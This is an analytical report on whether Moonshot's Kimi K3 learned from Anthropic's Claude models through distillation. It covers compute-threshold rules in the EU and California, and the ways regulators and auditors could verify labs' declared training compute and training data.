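Nathan Lambert, who trained open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in his newsletter Interconnects (*Kimi K3*) that if distillation contributed to K3's ability, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree". He thinks Moonshot did the same work as the leading American companies, and did it well. He doesn't rule out that Moonshot used some Claude text, and on the podcast he says he thinks Chinese labs use strong models such as Claude Opus for some of their fine-tuning data.

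One of his two main reasons for thinking the effect is small is that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He says the best open dataset of worked reasoning still relies on QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and that people who tried newer and stronger teachers haven't found a reliable improvement. This is a good reason to doubt that access to Fable would automatically produce a model like K3, although Moonshot may know techniques that academic groups don't.

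Lambert's other reason is that recent gains come mostly from reinforcement learning, where a rival's model is harder to use. A large run involves millions of attempts, and he argues that having Fable grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow. A leading lab might still consider the expense worth paying. Grading 51.2 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each would mean reading about 2.6 trillion tokens, which would cost \$7.7 million at K3's price of \$3 per million input tokens. Fable cost about 2.6 times as much per task as K3 on Moonshot's coding benchmark, and at that ratio the grading would cost around \$20 million. Time is the bigger obstacle, because grading that many attempts in 18 days would take 2.8 million requests a day, which is close to the peak of the Alibaba campaign and difficult to hide. Moonshot would need far fewer requests if it used a small sample of Fable's grades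 to train its own grader.

Lambert wrote his article before Moonshot released the weights or the technical report, and he supports open models. He has built similar systems, so his judgement is informed, but he hasn't measured how much K3 gained from Claude. Still, his conclusion fits the timeline, and it is easier to defend than the claim that K3 is good only because Moonshot copied Fable.

### What the public record supports

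The likeliest account is that Moonshot pre-trained K3 itself, and that Claude's answers, mostly from models older than Fable, influenced its fine-tuning directly or through earlier Kimi models. Anthropic's February attribution and the long history of Kimi models calling themselves Claude both point that way, but neither proves it. The evidence for each claim varies a good deal:

| Claim | What the public record supports |
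|---|---|
| K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active | Anyone with the weights can verify it |
| K3's pre-training took about $10^{25}$ FLOP | Consistent with the design if Moonshot used about 16 trillion tokens; the true total could easily be three times as high |
| K3's recipe is 2.5 times as efficient as K2's | Plausible, but outsiders can test only the part that comes from the published design |
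| K3 learned from older Claude models | Probable, but not verified |
| Moonshot used Fable 5 late in K3's training | Possible in the time available; officials assert it, but outsiders can't test their evidence |
| Fable 5 is the main source of K3's ability | Very unlikely, given the dates |
| K3 learned from OpenAI's models | Possible; OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot doesn't establish it for K3 |

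## What disclosures or proofs would make these claims checkable?

Outsiders can't check Kimi K3's training compute because Moonshot left out the number of training tokens and the GPU-hours. Publishing both would let outsiders check whether the figures are consistent, but verifying them would require someone independent to see the lab's records or repeat part of the training.

### What labs disclose now

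*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, and companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute. IBM scored 95, AI21 Labs 66, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies, but some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute in 2024 ($6.00 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP) but not in 2025.

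Nine of the questions concern compute. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek four of the nine points, for disclosing the training time, the hardware, the cluster's owner and the split of GPU-hours between stages. DeepSeek got no point for the final run's compute because it never stated a total in FLOP, although anyone can calculate one from its parameters and tokens. The index's example of a satisfactory answer is a total of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with a link to an industry guide on counting. A lab that published only that would score higher than DeepSeek on this question, but its claim would be much harder to check.

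DeepSeek got two of the 12 points for how it acquired its data, both for describing its synthetic data. The question about synthetic data asks only for the five largest sources by volume, so answers from a rival's model could matter a great deal in post-training and still be too few to be listed. Another question asks which models the new one derives from, including any teacher used for distillation, but the researchers can score only what a company says.

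### The European Union's rules

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, once a model reaches the threshold or its provider expects it to, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and supply supporting information. Providers of models below the threshold must also document their training compute, training time and energy use, and show regulators the documents on request, though the Act exempts many of the open-source ones.

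The Act doesn't require providers to publish any of these figures. It does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which gives outsiders a hint about training compute. But the Commission can also list a model for its capabilities, so being listed doesn't prove that training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP each, well below the threshold. K3 is close enough to the threshold for the counting rules to matter. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, pre-training took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the threshold. Adding a reinforcement learning run of $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the size used in the earlier illustration, would put the total over it.

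Synthetic data could also decide a close case, because the Act counts the compute used to generate it. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving that compute out when the data is reusable, so that the rules don't favour labs that buy synthetic data over labs that make their own. They would count a teacher model's compute only when it depends on the student model's current state, for example when the teacher supplies probabilities that guide the student's training. They would also leave out the compute that trained the teacher.

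Under their rule, training a student model on a rival's written answers would add only the student's own training compute to the declared total, which can be very little. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A student could therefore stay below a compute threshold that its teacher had passed.

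The public summary of training data, which the Act also requires, is more useful for claims about distillation. In the synthetic data section of its template, the Commission asks providers to name the models on the market that generated the data. An outsider can compare the names with other evidence but can't confirm that the list is complete. Providers may also leave names out, as OpenAI did with the third-party models it used for GPT-6 Astra.

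### California's threshold and Anthropic's proposal

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a training compute threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), this total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue. The law doesn't require developers to publish their compute totals.

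Even specialists have disagreed about which models SB 53 covers. The Carnegie Endowment cited outside estimates that a few models exceeded the law's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model did, because the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The claim of several orders of magnitude is wrong, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already reached $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2024, a little over a third of the threshold.

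*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. Lawmakers weakened verification by removing a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, a change made to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that SB 53 places duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, also covered compute providers and auditors. Compute providers hold some of the best evidence about the size of a training run.

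In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP that would apply only to developers that also earn more than \$500 million a year from AI or spend more than \$1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company later said that most of its 2026 models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, which helps explain the proposal. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that a $10^{26}$ threshold can miss capable models and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

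David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a bill based on Anthropic's ideas would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The number of models above the compute threshold will certainly grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103–306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45–148 above $10^{26}$. But the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June proposal would exclude most start-ups, however much compute they used.

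Sacks also estimated that the leading models used roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days after he spoke, Anthropic said that most of its models that year had used less than a tenth of that amount.

For the largest labs, outsiders could more easily tell whether a model was above the lower threshold of $10^{25}$. Nesov's two estimates for Claude Opus 4.x are on opposite sides of California's threshold, but both are far above $10^{25}$. Models like K3 would be harder to classify.

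Anthropic's proposal wouldn't make the totals public either. It would require independent evaluators to keep a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. It would give developers channels for reporting distillation attacks on their own models to a government agency and to one another, but it wouldn't require them to disclose whose models they had learned from.

### How a regulator could check a declared total

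Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require two estimates of every model's compute, one from parameters and tokens and one from hardware. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the provider had broken the rules, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That threshold is loose enough that a lab could declare $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP when its hardware figures implied $5 \times 10^{25}$, so the regulator would also need to examine the inputs to the estimates.

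They recommend using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the official figure:

$$C = \frac{2\,C_1 C_2}{C_1 + C_2}$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower estimate. If the two methods gave $0.7 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the harmonic mean would be $0.93 \times 10^{25}$, just under the European threshold of $10^{25}$, while the ordinary average would be $1.05 \times 10^{25}$, just over it.

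Comparing two figures from the same lab only tests whether they are consistent. Electricity records could provide independent evidence. At 700 watts per chip, the 2.664 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's pre-training would have used about 1.9 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Twice as many GPU-hours would have used twice as much electricity. A regulator would need meter readings for the right machines and dates, obtained from the utility or data centre rather than the lab.

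Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented, how they were connected and for how long. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time gives a ceiling on the customer's training compute, and activity data can narrow the estimate. Erben and colleagues think this method is technically feasible because cloud companies already collect much of the data. The method works less well when the cloud company and the lab are closely linked, and not at all when a lab trains on its own machines, as DeepSeek did. A lab can also split its work between several cloud companies, so that each company's records cover only part of it.

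A regulator also has to know that a lab hasn't left out a cluster. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips had about a fiftieth of that speed. At 40% utilization, they could have reached the European threshold in 143 days:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{2{,}048 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400} \approx 143 \text{ days}$$

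A register of only the largest clusters would miss many runs that the law covers. Whistleblower protections could help, because employees know about undeclared machines. Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology doesn't exist yet and would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments worldwide.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a more direct approach in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In a proof of training data, the developer gives a verifier a record of the training run, and the verifier tests whether that record could have produced the model:

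1. During training, the developer saves the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights.
2. The developer commits to the record by handing over cryptographic hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the files later.
3. After training, the verifier confirms that the last checkpoint matches the finished model.
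4. The verifier picks some segments at random, restarts training from the checkpoint before each one, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the segments match, the record supports both the token count and the compute figure. The cost depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to catch. If the developer forged a share $f$ of the segments, the chance that $n$ random reruns include at least one forged segment is about:

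$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a training run were divided into 1,000 segments and 10% of them were forged, rerunning 30 segments chosen at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one forged segment. For DeepSeek-V3, that would take 3% of the pre-training hours, or about 80,000 GPU-hours, which would cost \$160,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of \$2 per GPU-hour. If only 1% of the segments were forged, similar confidence would require about 300 reruns, or 30% of the original compute. The lab would also have to store a checkpoint for each segment. At 12 bytes per parameter, for the weights and the values needed to resume training, each V3 checkpoint would take up about 8 terabytes, and 1,000 of them would take up 8 petabytes.

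Choi and colleagues also found a test that uses less compute. A model briefly predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can look for this effect in the checkpoints without retraining. The test needs only forward passes, which take $2N$ FLOP per token instead of the $6N$ needed for training.

A dishonest developer might invent checkpoints that lead smoothly to weights it obtained some other way, or choose a convenient random starting point. Requiring developers to commit in advance to the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, prevents the second attack. In the researchers' experiments, the methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known on earlier schemes. Small amounts of hidden data are harder to detect because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The verifier therefore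 has to accept small differences between checkpoints, and the hidden data may cause differences no larger than these.

Rerunning random parts of pre-training would almost certainly miss distillation if a rival's answers were a tiny share of the training tokens. But the verifier could rerun all of the fine-tuning, which often takes little compute. DeepSeek-V3's entire post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the total. Long reinforcement learning runs would take far more compute to repeat, and the developer would also have to record every answer the model gave and every score it received.

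A valid proof shows which text a model was trained on, but not who wrote it. If a lab labelled Claude's answers as its own model's output, retraining on the same text would still produce a matching model.

### What an audit would need to see

An auditor with access to internal records could settle much more than an outsider can. The evidence needed depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the auditor would need | What could still be wrong |
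|---|---|---|
| Training took a stated amount of compute | Job logs, chip counts, architecture and token counts, plus power or billing records | The lab may have used a cluster it didn't show |
| The lab trained on a rival's answers | The lab's training data and the rival's request logs | The same text may also have been on public web pages |
| The lab did not train on a rival's answers | Training data for every stage, grading logs, and proof that this data produced the model | A supplier may have sold the lab answers without naming the model that wrote them |

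Confirming distillation is easier than ruling it out. If 1% of a lab's fine-tuning examples came from Claude, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. An auditor could then search Anthropic's private records for the sampled texts. Many long matches that appear nowhere on the web would be close to conclusive evidence of distillation, especially if the requests that produced them came from accounts linked to the lab.

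Finding no matches would be much weaker evidence. The lab might have paraphrased the answers or shown the auditor an incomplete dataset. If the lab used the rival's model only to grade its own model's attempts, the training text would contain none of the rival's writing. So the auditor would also need records of how the lab scored those attempts and of its payments to other AI services and data suppliers.

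Some of the necessary records may soon exist for other reasons. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log all their computing work in GPU-hours, with the type of chip, the model and the data involved. The logs are meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, and the public would see only how a lab divides its compute between activities. But an auditor could use the same logs to add up the GPU-hours spent on one model. Dean and Larsen argue that basic logging would be too easy to cheat and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be far more precise than any outside estimate of a closed model's training compute.

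Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down the company's compute and announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. These evaluators would have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the division of compute. The planned tasks don't include confirming a model's training compute, but the same access might make that possible.

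### Secrecy, cost and privacy

Labs keep training compute secret mainly because disclosing it could help competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's own disclosure had a competitive downside, but thought the subject important enough to justify it. A total in FLOP gives competitors limited information, because a small model trained on many tokens can use as much compute as a large model trained on few. But it is almost impossible for outsiders to check the total without parameter and token counts, which are the details labs most want to protect.

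An auditor could get around this by examining the inputs in private and publishing only a conclusion, such as "below $10^{26}$ FLOP". Readers would have to trust the auditor, so it should be financially independent of the lab and free to say when the lab had withheld something, as METR was in its review of Anthropic.

A lab that plans a training run already knows its token count, chip count and utilization, so publishing them costs almost nothing. A full proof is expensive because it requires storing petabytes of checkpoints and repeating part of the run, so it would make sense only for the largest models or for a specific dispute.

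Privacy matters most for distillation audits. A provider's request logs contain customers' conversations, and a lab's training data may include personal information or text licensed under confidential terms. Neither company has to show its files to the other. Each could use a shared secret key to convert short passages into coded fingerprints, and the auditor could look for matches without reading the rest of the text. This search would miss paraphrased answers, so the auditor might still have to read some of the text.

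An American provider and a Chinese lab would also have to accept the same auditor, and neither government is likely to welcome an inspector chosen by the other. The European Union can demand documents from companies in both countries if they offer models in its market. Checking those documents against physical records would be harder, because Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.
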